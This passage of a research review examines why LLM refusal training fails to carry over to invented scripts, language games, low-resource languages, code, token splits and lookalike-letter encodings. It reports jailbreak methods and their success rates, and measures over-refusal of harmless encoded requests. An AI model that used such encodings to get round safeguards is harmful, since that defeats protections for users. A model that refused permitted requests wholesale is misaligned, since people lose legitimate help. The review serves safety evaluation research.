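| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 to 2 | 43 | 11 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 12 | 28 |

Most of Gemini's rise to 43% therefore depended on the harmful examples in its prompt. Claude's result moved in the opposite direction, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the harmful examples made Claude more likely to refuse, but nobody has tested that. The 11% and 28% figures are better estimates of the script's own effect on these two models, though the study doesn't report how much they vary between runs. Its abstract gives only the 43% figure for Gemini.

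### Other scripts, models and requests

The effect appeared with more than one encoding. Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers to 73.3% of requests in a script that encodes letters in pairs, compared with 4.7% in English, and to 66.7% in a script whose codes vary in length, compared with 11.0% in English. Reversing the text, which involves no substitution, raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe answers from 1.0% to 23.3% and lowered its score on any ability test by at most seven points. All of these rewritings operate on characters, so the study provides no evidence on changes to the words themselves, such as a new dialect or writing style.

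Larger open models behaved much like the small ones. The rate rose from 2% to 63% for Llama3-70B and from 11% to 67% for Gemma-4-31B, and neither model's ability scores changed by more than four points.

On HarmBench, which covers a wider range of harms, four models showed rises of 22 to 52 points. The effect was much smaller in three-message conversations, where the fine-tuned Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers in 13.3% of English cases and 18.7% of cases in the script. A gap measured on single requests may therefore overstate the effect when harmful intent builds up over several turns.

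### Adding noise to the script

If unsafe answers depend on the model reading the request, making the text unreadable should prevent them. The researchers tested this on Llama3-8B by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the encoded text. Replacement had much the same effect as deletion. The table shows results for deletion and insertion at moderate and heavy levels. All scores are percentages for text in the script.

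| Noise | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 20% | 2 | 5 | 19 | 18 |
| Deletion, 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Insertion, 20% | 2 | 3 | 10 | 61 |
| Insertion, 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 36 |

As expected, ability and unsafe answers fell sharply together under deletion. At the heavy level of insertion, however, the model could answer almost no test questions but still gave unsafe answers to more than a third of harmful requests.

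A human audit checked whether the automatic judges had mistaken gibberish for harmful content. At an insertion rate of 30%, 37 of 100 replies to harmful requests followed the instruction coherently and another seven were partly relevant, for a total of 44%, close to the judges' 45%. Of 100 harmless counterparts, 28 got a coherent reply and 12 a partly relevant one. The model evidently still understood the gist of many requests.

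Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the difference between the kinds of noise. Insertion keeps all the original characters in order, whereas deletion and replacement destroy some of them. No experiment has isolated this as the cause. The audit also suggests that safety training had little effect here, because the model followed harmful instructions at least as often as harmless ones.

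### Flattery and stereotypes

Besides safety, Li and colleagues tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, and reliance on stereotypes. The sycophancy test counts how often a model chooses the user's position over the reference answer. The stereotype test describes two people without giving enough information to answer a question about them. In one item, the model has to say whether a janitor or a professor did better at school, and the correct answer is that it can't be determined.

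| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash, English → script | GPT-4.1 mini, English → script |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user against the reference answer | 52.0 → 68.7 | 56.0 → 70.3 |
| Chooses the stereotyped answer | 2.0 → 15.7 | 7.3 → 28.7 |

Both models got worse on both measures, which suggests that the weakness isn't limited to refusals. The evidence is less clear than for harmful requests, though, because a model that read the script slightly less well might not notice that the description gives too little information to answer. It might then guess, and some of its guesses would match the stereotype. The rate of stereotyped answers doesn't distinguish this guessing from a real increase in bias. Gemini's prompt and GPT-4.1 mini's training data also contained harmful examples in these tests, so the change of script may not be the only cause.

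### Language games and narrow refusal training

Refusals practised in English did not carry over to the script, but refusals practised in one unusual form might still carry over to another. Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* with language games, which rewrite words by a simple rule that players can apply in their heads. Pig Latin, for instance, moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "many hands" becomes "anymay andshay". The researchers applied four established games and eight rules of their own to two large sets of harmful requests.

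Long and colleagues first attacked nine models from 2024 without any extra training. With the established games, the attack success rate ranged from 79% to 97% for GPT-4o and from 10% to 26% for Llama3.1-8B. These rates are now out of date. They also don't isolate the effect of the game, because the prompts urged the models to answer and told them not to refuse, and the paper reports no comparison with the same instructions around plain English. Long and colleagues did not measure the models' ordinary ability in each game either. Human annotators counted irrelevant replies as failed attacks, so Llama3.1-8B's low rate may reflect poor comprehension of the prompts as much as successful refusal.

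The rates also depended on which requests the researchers chose. For one of the invented rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 80% of one set and 10% of the other. In another part of the study, an automated tool searched for a rule that worked well against each model. For eight of the nine models, the rule it found succeeded on at least 90% of the full AdvBench set. For the ninth, the rule succeeded on every request in the small trial set but on only 43% of the full set. Li and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by fixing their script before they knew how the models would respond.

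The training experiment is more informative. Long and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-70B to refuse harmful requests in one invented format at a time. They added ordinary questions and answers in that format so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Then they tested the model in all eight formats. The table compares attack success rates, in percent, before and after this training. The ranges in the second column cover the two sets of requests.

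| Format tested | Before refusal training | After training in a different format | After training in the same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91–95 | 42–51 | 2 |
| 2 | 66–70 | 26–37 | 2 |
| 3 | 80 | 28–40 | 4 |
| 4 | 83–84 | 23–29 | 3 |
| 5 | 74–79 | 41–51 | 6 |
| 6 | 51 | 47–53 | 8 |
| 7 | 55–60 | 65–72 | 2 |
| 8 | 22–25 | 68–75 | 1 |

Training nearly eliminated unsafe answers in the format it used but left many in the others. Long and colleagues conclude that the defence does not transfer reliably, but in their figures some of the refusal behaviour does seem to spread to other formats. A developer could not predict which ones. In formats 1 to 5, training in a different format substantially reduced the rate of unsafe answers, by well over half in format 4. It made no difference in format 6, and the rate rose in formats 7 and 8.

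Two further results make the pattern harder to explain. When the researchers trained the model on formats 2 to 8 together, it still gave unsafe answers to 76% of requests in format 1, a higher rate than after training on any one of those formats alone. They also tested a model trained to refuse in format 1 on variants that follow the same rule but insert different characters. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2% to between 75% and 98%. These variants benefited less from the training than some quite different formats had, although one would expect the closest variants to benefit most. All of these results come from one model and one fine-tuning method, so the details may not hold elsewhere.

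*Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* (Peng, 2024), an earlier paper from the same line of work, had already concluded that safety knowledge fails to generalise across linguistic formats. The later training results agree with Li and colleagues that refusal examples work very well in the form the model was trained on. They reduced unsafe answers to 8.3% in Li and colleagues' script and to between 1% and 8% in the language games. The two groups used different models, rules and ways of judging answers, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of either set-up.

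### Uneven safety across 121 models

These experiments cover few models, and many are small or old. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, offer much broader but less direct evidence. They ran 121 models through 46 tests in nine groups, with the companies' own filters switched on. They split the tests into 215 categories, such as topics and types of attack, and scored models from 0 to 100. For each test, they subtracted a model's worst category score from its best, and they averaged the differences.

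| Group of tests | Average gap between best and worst category | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 47.0 | 17.8 |
| Safety on harmful content | 16.8 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary tasks in unfamiliar styles | 13.6 | 4.4 |

In the last group of tests, models judge the sentiment of texts rewritten in, for example, Shakespearean or biblical English, or with typing errors. Performance on these texts was fairly even, whereas resistance to jailbreaks varied widely within a test. The gap between the best and worst scores is a crude way to compare groups because it tends to grow with the number of categories. But the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, ranks the three groups in the same order.

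Scores for individual models show a similar contrast. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, results on unfamiliar styles ranged only from 82 to 92, while resistance to jailbreaks ranged from 47 to nearly 100. GPT-4o scored 97.5 for safety on harmful content but 51.4 for resistance to jailbreaks. Claude 4.5 scored 97.0 and 98.5 on the same two measures, so a large drop under attack isn't inevitable.

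Deniz and colleagues compare current safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does poorly on new ones. The comparison is consistent with the experiments on invented scripts and language games, but Deniz and colleagues' data can't confirm it for encodings. Only one of their three jailbreak tests uses ciphers. The other two use manipulative prompts or a second model that keeps rewording the request. All the tests are in English, and none measures ability and safety on the same encoded text, so a model may score well on the cipher test only because it reads ciphers poorly.

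## Unfamiliar languages, program code and token splits

Researchers have to teach a model an invented script before testing it, but models learn during ordinary training to handle Swahili, program code and English words split into unusual pieces. The two conditions for under-generalisation, preserved ability and weaker safety, apply to these inputs as they do to ciphers. Most of the studies measure safety much more carefully than ability, so the evidence for preserved ability is usually weaker.

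### GPT-4 in low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for models to learn from, however many people speak it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 12 languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They labelled each reply by hand as unsafe, refused or unclear. The table gives percentages for English and the four low-resource languages. The last column leaves out the unclear replies.

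| Language | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear | Unsafe, among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Zulu | 53 | 17 | 30 | 76 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43 | 45 | 12 | 49 |
| Hmong | 29 | 5 | 67 | 86 |
| Guarani | 16 | 18 | 66 | 47 |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of four languages with little digital text. It therefore describes an attacker with four attempts at each request. Counted in the same way, the rate was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of digital text and 11% for four with a lot.

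About two thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. It often just named the language or translated the request into English, and it sometimes misread a word, for example taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. The low rates of unsafe answers in these two languages are therefore partly due to poor understanding. When GPT-4 replied clearly in Hmong, it complied more often than in Zulu, although the requests it understood may not be typical of the whole set.

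The same version of GPT-4 complied with only one of the 520 requests in Base64. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against Base64 attacks by then, though if so, it did not extend to Zulu.

### Ten languages on newer models

Later commercial models did much better on plain requests than GPT-4 did in 2023. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages on AdvBench and on 200 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid.

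They also tried two jailbreaks. One rewrites the request in logical notation, and the other surrounds it with instructions and strings that discourage refusal, which an earlier team had tuned on GPT-4o. The next table shows their HarmBench results, averaged separately over four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers for the high-resource group, then the low-resource group.

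| Model | Plain request | Logical notation | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 / 6 | 56 / 60 | 21 / 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 / 3 | 8 / 15 | 23 / 26 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 11 / 40 | 60 / 43 | 43 / 85 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11 / 50 | 65 / 38 | 93 / 71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 / 30 | 54 / 39 | 97 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 / 36 | 70 / 27 | 95 / 72 |

On plain requests, the gap between languages was large in the open models and nearly absent in GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. Both commercial models gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of plain AdvBench requests in each of the ten languages. The 2023 finding no longer holds for leading commercial models in these languages. The ten languages did not include Zulu, Hmong, Scottish Gaelic or Guarani, so the comparison with GPT-4's results is indirect.

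Atil and colleagues conclude that the pattern reverses under attack and high-resource languages become more vulnerable. Their figures support this only for some models. All four open models were less safe in the high-resource languages when requests came in logical notation, and so were the three smaller ones with the tuned prompt. But GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Llama3.1-70B were still less safe in the low-resource languages with the tuned prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 82% of requests in Bengali and 15% in English. Sonnet 4 gave none in English and 47.5% in Swahili, though its rate on plain requests was 6% in both, so a model that refuses plain requests equally often in two languages can still be much easier to attack in one of them.

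Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow the unusual instructions better in languages they know well, which would make English less safe under these attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo similarly looked safe in Base64 because it was worse at reading the encoding and so complied less. Results for the Qwen models fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-14B was safer than Qwen2.5-7B in English but less safe in Swahili, where it gave unsafe answers to 40% of plain HarmBench requests, compared with 17% for the smaller model. The smaller model may simply have understood less Swahili, but we can't tell from the published rates because they leave out how many replies were invalid.

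### Misunderstanding a language and being unsafe in it

The way researchers count replies makes an enormous difference here. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested three open models with seven or eight billion weights on 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages. They compared four forms of text:

- Standard machine translation.
- Code-switching, which mixes languages within a sentence, as in "Many hands make trabajo ligero".
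- Transliteration, which writes a language in another script, so that Russian "спасибо" (thank you) becomes "spasibo".
- Translationese, which here means text that has passed back and forth between two languages by machine translation.

With standard translation, attacks on Llama3.1-8B succeeded about 8% of the time in the best-resourced languages, over 70% in the two lower-resource groups, and 100% in Yoruba. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili succeeded 96% of the time.

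Atil and colleagues tested the same Qwen model on AdvBench in Swahili and found unsafe answers to only 36% of plain requests. The requests and translations may differ somewhat, but the two studies define success very differently. Ifebi and colleagues discard replies that are very short, garbled or in the wrong language, then count every remaining reply that a guard model doesn't classify as a refusal, including fluent replies that miss the point. Atil and colleagues count only replies that the judge labels unsafe. Much of the 96% may therefore consist of replies that neither refuse nor help. The 36% is also uncertain, because native speakers had checked samples of the judge's labels in the other languages but not yet in Swahili.

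The 100% result in Yoruba needs the same caution. In the later stages of processing, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations) could barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in Yoruba and Zulu. If a model does not represent what a request is about, it cannot refuse the request because it is harmful.

The most useful comparisons in *Minionese* keep the language fixed and change only the form. Aya-Expanse-8B failed to refuse 14% of requests in standard Korean, 51% in Korean translationese and 98% in Korean written in Latin letters. Llama3.1-8B's rate for Korean in Latin letters was 99%. Aya's knowledge of Korean can't explain the differences between its rates by itself, although it may read Korean less well in Latin letters. One result that the paper does not explain is a reason not to rely too heavily on the transliteration figures. Yoruba already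 uses Latin letters, so transliteration should hardly change it, yet Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 75% to zero.

Code-switching had a more consistent effect across languages. Aya failed to refuse 62% of requests that mixed English with Zulu, and Llama3.1-8B failed to refuse 85%. Most of each sentence is still in English, so a model's poor Zulu is less likely to prevent it from identifying the subject of the request, unless the key words are in Zulu.

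Native speakers can separate misunderstanding from unsafe behaviour more directly. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had them read the replies of four open models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The readers found several different failures:

- Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili and complied with it. This is a failure of safety.
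- In Twi, models repeated themselves or copied the request, and one of them, AfriqueQwen, inserted Bible verses. Replies like these show that the model could not work in the language.
- Qwen2.5 produced corrupted script in Amharic and drifted into Chinese and Japanese.
- AfriqueQwen also complied with harmful requests in English, so its unsafe answers in other languages may owe nothing to the change of language.

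These findings are qualitative and include no counts. The same readers judged Mistral's understanding of Swahili weak overall, so the one fluent reply shows that the failure can occur but not that it is common.

Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to produce a phrase from a list of standard refusals. The average was about 1%, which they describe as a failure to refuse in over 98.8% of cases. This overstates the result, because a model can refuse in other words or in another language.

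### What literal translation leaves out

Most multilingual tests only translate an English set of harmful requests, so they cover what English speakers worry about, in phrases that a speaker of the other language might never use. Idioms cause particular trouble. "Break a leg" wishes an actor luck in English, but a word-for-word translation may sound like a threat. Conversely, a dangerous request in a local idiom can look innocent when read literally, and a translated test will never include it.

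Oppong and colleagues prepared two versions of each request. Native speakers corrected a machine translation to produce a literal version, then rewrote it with local references and natural phrasing while keeping its harmful intent. Models often misread both versions, and in several cases the literal one conveyed the intent more reliably.

Local phrasing had no consistent effect on safety. The models' internal activations usually contained more of the English refusal signal for the literal version in Hausa and Twi, but Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern in Amharic. The average probability of a standard refusal phrase was practically the same for literal requests (1.05%) and localised ones (1.15%). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that local phrasing makes models less safe, but it does show that literal translations are a poor substitute for what people actually write. A developer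 who tests only on translations cannot tell how a model will respond to local phrasing.

### Program code and logical notation

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) placed harmful requests inside short programs and tested eight models that are now obsolete. The average attack success rate rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as the input moved further from natural language. The last rise came entirely from Claude 2 and two versions of GPT-4. Rates for the other five models fell, apparently because weaker models often could not work out what the request was. The programs also asked the models to fill in missing code, and Ren and colleagues suspect that training on code had taught models to prioritise finishing the program over avoiding harm. If they are right, the success rates reflect competing objectives as well as the unfamiliar form of the input.

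The closest later test is Atil and colleagues' use of logical notation, which raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers in English from 4% to 61% on HarmBench and left Sonnet 4's at 6%. Sonnet 4 usually explained why the action was dangerous, and sometimes treated the formula as an exercise in formal logic. The notation can't be the whole cause, because replacing the words inside the formulas with synonyms often changed the rates considerably. The study didn't measure how well either model handled harmless requests in the same notation.

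*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites an unpublished benchmark in which 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but complied more often when asked for a program that would do the harm. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Both requests may be in ordinary English, but they ask for different outputs. Such a gap is a weakness in safety training, but it falls outside under-generalisation as defined earlier, because asking for a program is not another way of asking for an explanation.

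### One text, many token splits

Splitting a word into tokens means deciding, at each gap between letters, whether to cut. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps, so it can be split in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. "Cat" has up to four splits (cat, c-at, ca-t and c-a-t), and "penguin" has up to 64. A split is usable only if the vocabulary contains every piece.

Models do surprisingly well with non-standard token splits, even though normal training leaves them out. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 standard tests, with the questions split at random or into single letters. The table shows the average percentage of normal performance each model kept.

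| Model | Random split | Single letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 91 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 88 | 79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73 | 62 |

Safety is less robust to unusual token splits. Geh and colleagues tested three small open models and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it helped with a harmful request. On AdvBench, unusual splits raised the average score from 0.02 for all three models to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.15 for Gemma 2 and 0.21 for OLMo 2. They also affected guard models. Llama Guard passed 16% of harmful AdvBench requests as safe, up from 3%.

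Changing the token split isolates the change of form more completely than any other encoding. The characters in each request stay the same, so neither a person reading the screen nor a filter that searches the text for forbidden words would detect a difference. Translation errors, odd spelling and missing cultural context can't explain the result, because none of them is present.

Geh and colleagues found these splits by searching for ones that made a compliant answer more likely. Some of the increase may therefore come from the search, as it does with optimised suffixes, rather than from unfamiliar splits in general. They did find that random splits further from the standard one tended to draw more harmful help, but they illustrate this with a single request. A test of random splits on a large set of requests would be better evidence.

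OLMo 2 is the only model for which the two studies together measured both ability and safety under altered token splits. It became less safe, but it also lost about a quarter of its ability under random splits, so it only loosely meets the first condition, that the model keeps its ability. Qwen2.5-7B meets that condition much better, but Geh and colleagues did not test that model.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which models learn to handle unusual token splits. Models with only pretraining seemed to grasp much of the meaning, but they treated the splits as misspellings and imitated them, so their replies became nonsense. Models began to reply fluently after the first stage of fine-tuning, which trains them on examples of requests and answers. This complicates the simple view that pretraining supplies broad abilities and fine-tuning supplies narrow safety. Fluent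 answering, learned by fine-tuning on standard splits, evidently generalises well to unusual ones, but refusal generalises less well.

Robustness to splits also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the ability tests in 27 languages. Random splits reduced performance by an average of 24% for Llama3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, and performance fell further in languages that tokenizers normally cut into more pieces. For Bengali, Telugu and seven other languages, Qwen's standard split is already close to one character per token, so random splits can't differ much from it. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that the loss of safety has been shown only in English. That finding may not carry over to languages in which unusual splits also damage understanding.

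The attack works only if the attacker can send tokens directly. A service that accepts only text splits it into tokens itself, in the standard way, and Geh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work there. Open models are exposed because anyone who runs one can choose its input tokens. Developers can also produce unusual splits by accident when they change a tokenizer after pretraining.

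### Ordinary users of unusual forms

Unfamiliar languages, program code and token splits can all weaken a model's refusals while leaving much of its ability intact, without a cipher or disguised letters. They differ in how much they change besides the request's form. A token split changes nothing a reader can see, while a translation can change the wording, script and cultural references at once. Program code lies in between, because the request's words may stay the same but the surrounding program gives the model a new task.

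Unfamiliar languages, program code and unusual token splits also differ from encodings in who uses them. Few people write to a chatbot in ROT13, so a service that declined all ROT13 messages would inconvenience few of its users. Rejecting unusual token splits would affect ordinary users even less, because typing never produces them. But rejecting program code would make an assistant useless to programmers.

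Blocking inputs in low-resource languages is not an acceptable remedy. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak these languages, and they are not disguising anything when they write in them. Speakers can also trigger the failure without trying to get round a model's training. A small open model may answer a dangerous question in Telugu that it would have refused in English.

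## What a refusal of encoded text does and does not show

A tester who sends only harmful requests can't distinguish a model that detects harmful content in encoded text from one that refuses all encoded text, because both refuse 100% of the requests.

The same ambiguity appears in large benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), built for the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight open models on 264 requests in hazardous categories, both in their original form and rewritten with eleven jailbreaks. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% with the jailbreaks, yet three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or may have refused them for looking like jailbreaks.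 Errors by the automatic judges could also explain the result. The test did not apply the same rewriting to harmless requests, so it can't show which explanation is right. The researchers advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

### The harm gap

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* adds the missing harmless requests. Researchers at Northeastern University used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and the 100 harmless requests paired with them by theme. For instance, a harmful request about defamation is paired with a harmless one on the same subject. A model that refuses the first and answers the second is responding to the harm and not just to the subject.

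The harm gap is the difference between the two refusal rates:

G = R_harmful − R_harmless

A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a gap of 100 percentage points between its two refusal rates. A gap of zero means that refusal doesn't depend on whether a request is harmful, but a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both have a gap of zero. Both refusal rates should therefore be reported with the gap.

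The researchers tested four open models with seven or eight billion weights. Their main encoding replaces some Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. The text still looks like ordinary English to a person, but the tokenizer receives different characters and splits them into about four times as many tokens. They include a short introduction to inform the model that the request is encoded. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, with each figure based on 100 requests.

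| Model | Plaintext, harmful / harmless | Gap | Lookalikes, harmful / harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 / 10 | 82 | 99 / 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 / 11 | 81 | 91 / 30 | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 / 16 | 79 | 93 / 48 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 / 1 | 37 | 91 / 63 | 28 |

In plaintext, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 82 points. With lookalike letters, it refused 99% of both, leaving no gap. Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same plaintext results but kept a gap of 61 points with lookalike letters. A benchmark that used only harmful requests with lookalike letters would show refusal rates of 99% for Llama and 91% for Qwen and rank Llama as safer, even though Llama's refusals no longer depended on what the requests asked for.

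With the encoding, Mistral-7B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose more, from 1% to 63%. The results for harmful requests alone would make it look like an even greater success.

Across the four models, refusal rates for harmful requests differ by up to 57 points in plaintext but only 8 under the encoding. For harmless requests, the spread grows from 15 points to 69. The researchers simulated four identical models and found that chance would typically produce a spread of about 4 points on encoded harmful requests, and rarely more than 7. The 8-point difference is therefore probably real, but too small to be much use for ranking models.

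The encoding reduces the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. This effect is well established for Llama, Tülu and Qwen, but Mistral's nine-point reduction could be chance. Because refusal rates are high, it is also unclear why the gap shrinks. The encoding may make it harder for the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may make the model more likely to refuse any request, which narrows the gap because the refusal rate for harmful requests has little room to rise.

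The researchers take no position on whether a model should refuse such text. Few people have an honest reason to write English in Cyrillic lookalikes, so a developer might accept blanket refusal as a precaution with little downside. A tester still needs to know that the model is refusing all such text, regardless of its content.

### The effect of the introduction

The researchers added a template-only condition, which puts the same introduction before a request in plain English, to separate the effect of the introduction from that of the changed characters. They did new runs of all three conditions, so some figures differ by a few points from those above. Each cell gives the figures for plaintext, template only and encoded, in that order.

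| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 → 83 → 99 | 83 → 16 → −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 → 12 → 33 | 82 → 80 → 55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 16 → 46 → 50 | 80 → 52 → 43 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 → 12 → 64 | 36 → 48 → 27 |

Llama refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in plain English when the introduction claimed that they were encoded. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank by 84 points, and the introduction accounted for 67 of them. Qwen's gap shrank by two points with the introduction and by another 25 when the characters changed. Mistral's gap grew with the introduction, because the model refused more of the harmful requests (60%, up from 37%), and then shrank when the characters changed.

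Two refusal rates for the same encoding may therefore not be comparable if the testers introduced it in different words. However, the introduction in the template-only condition is false because nothing in the request is encoded, and a model may be reacting to that mismatch rather than to the mention of an encoding. The experiment doesn't separate these two reactions.

### A second encoding

The cross-model results come from one encoding because few others were usable. Of the seven encodings the researchers screened, only two were readable and gave stable measurements on more than one model. These small models couldn't read Base64 at all. The second usable encoding replaces ordinary letters with the bold mathematical alphabet in Unicode, the standard catalogue of computer characters.

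| Model | Bold letters, harmful / harmless refused (%) | Gap, bold letters | Gap, lookalikes, same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 / 41 | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 / 9 | 77 | 59 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 44 / 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 100 | none (could not read it) | 25 |

Bold letters produced a different failure. Llama and Tülu could decode them, but they refused only 59% and 44% of the harmful requests, compared with more than 90% in plaintext. This is much closer to under-generalisation, although a reply can be safe without being a refusal. With lookalike letters, the same two models' main error was refusing harmless requests. A model can evidently be too cautious in one encoding and too permissive in another, so a result for one encoding is weak evidence about others.

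The results for bold letters also weaken the argument that harmful requests alone can't distinguish between models. The three models that could read the letters refused between 44% and 86% of harmful requests. Ranking them by these rates was still misleading, because it placed Llama above Tülu, whose harm gap was twice as large.

### One model at three stages of training

These four models differ in their data and training methods, so comparing them can't show what safety training contributes. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, started from one pretrained base and released the model after each of three training stages. The stages are, in order, fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The last column subtracts the encoded gap from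 the plaintext gap.

| After training on | Plaintext, harmful / harmless refused (%) | Gap | Lookalikes, harmful / harmless refused (%) | Gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 100 / 45 | 55 | 99 / 79 | 20 | 35 |
| Answer pairs | 96 / 17 | 79 | 90 / 61 | 29 | 50 |
| Checkable tasks | 96 / 16 | 80 | 94 / 48 | 46 | 34 |

Between the first training stage and the last, the encoded gap grew by 26 points (95% interval 14 to 38) and the plaintext gap by 25. The model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, whether they were encoded or in plaintext, but the encoded gap remained smaller than the plaintext gap by about the same amount.

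Refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, an improvement that a test with only harmful requests would not have shown. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance and, if real, would suggest a slightly less safe model.

The researchers conclude that training raises the two gaps in parallel, but the middle row shows that the gaps grew unevenly. The second stage raised the plaintext gap by 24 points and the encoded gap by nine, while the third raised the plaintext gap by one and the encoded gap by 17. The near-equal totals may be a coincidence of this training recipe.

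Plaintext results were essential here too. An earlier version of the analysis lacked them, and the researchers interpreted the drop in refusals of harmless encoded requests as a recovery specific to the encoding. They withdrew that claim when they found that refusals of harmless plaintext requests had fallen by about as much, from 45% to 16%.

### Checking that the model can read the text

A harm gap is hard to interpret if the model decoded one set of requests better than the other. The researchers first measured decoding only on harmful requests, then tested both sets after a reader asked whether the model decoded them equally well. For lookalike letters, the decoding rates for harmful and harmless requests were within two points of each other in three of the models. Tülu decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones, a difference too small to explain its harm gap.

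The tests also included two encodings that none of the models could decode at all. According to the judge, the models refused nearly all requests in both. Refusal rates alone therefore don't show whether a model understood a request, since Llama had a similar rate with lookalike letters, which it could mostly decode.

Decoding can also serve as the safety test itself. Maskey and colleagues used it this way in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, their study of five models from 2024. They distinguish instruction refusal, which is a model's unwillingness to process a harmful request, from generation safety, which is its unwillingness to produce harmful text. To measure the two separately, they asked models to decode harmless texts, harmful instructions and the openings of harmful answers, and computed two differences:

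Δ_instruction = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful instructions

Δ_response = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful answers

Decoding an instruction only reveals the instruction, so Maskey and colleagues treat a large Δ_instruction as over-refusal. Decoding a harmful answer makes the model write that answer, so they want Δ_response to be large. The table shows the percentage of texts that three of the models decoded exactly, averaged over four simple ciphers.

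| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers | Δ_instruction | Δ_response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71 | 46 | 51 | 25 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 42 | 47 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 18 |

GPT-4o hardly withheld anything, and it exactly decoded 95% of the harmful answers in the Caesar cipher. GPT-4o mini withheld answers more than instructions, which Maskey and colleagues prefer, though the difference is a single point on exact matches. Claude withheld instructions slightly more than answers. GPT-4o mini and Claude read the ciphers too poorly for either difference to mean much.

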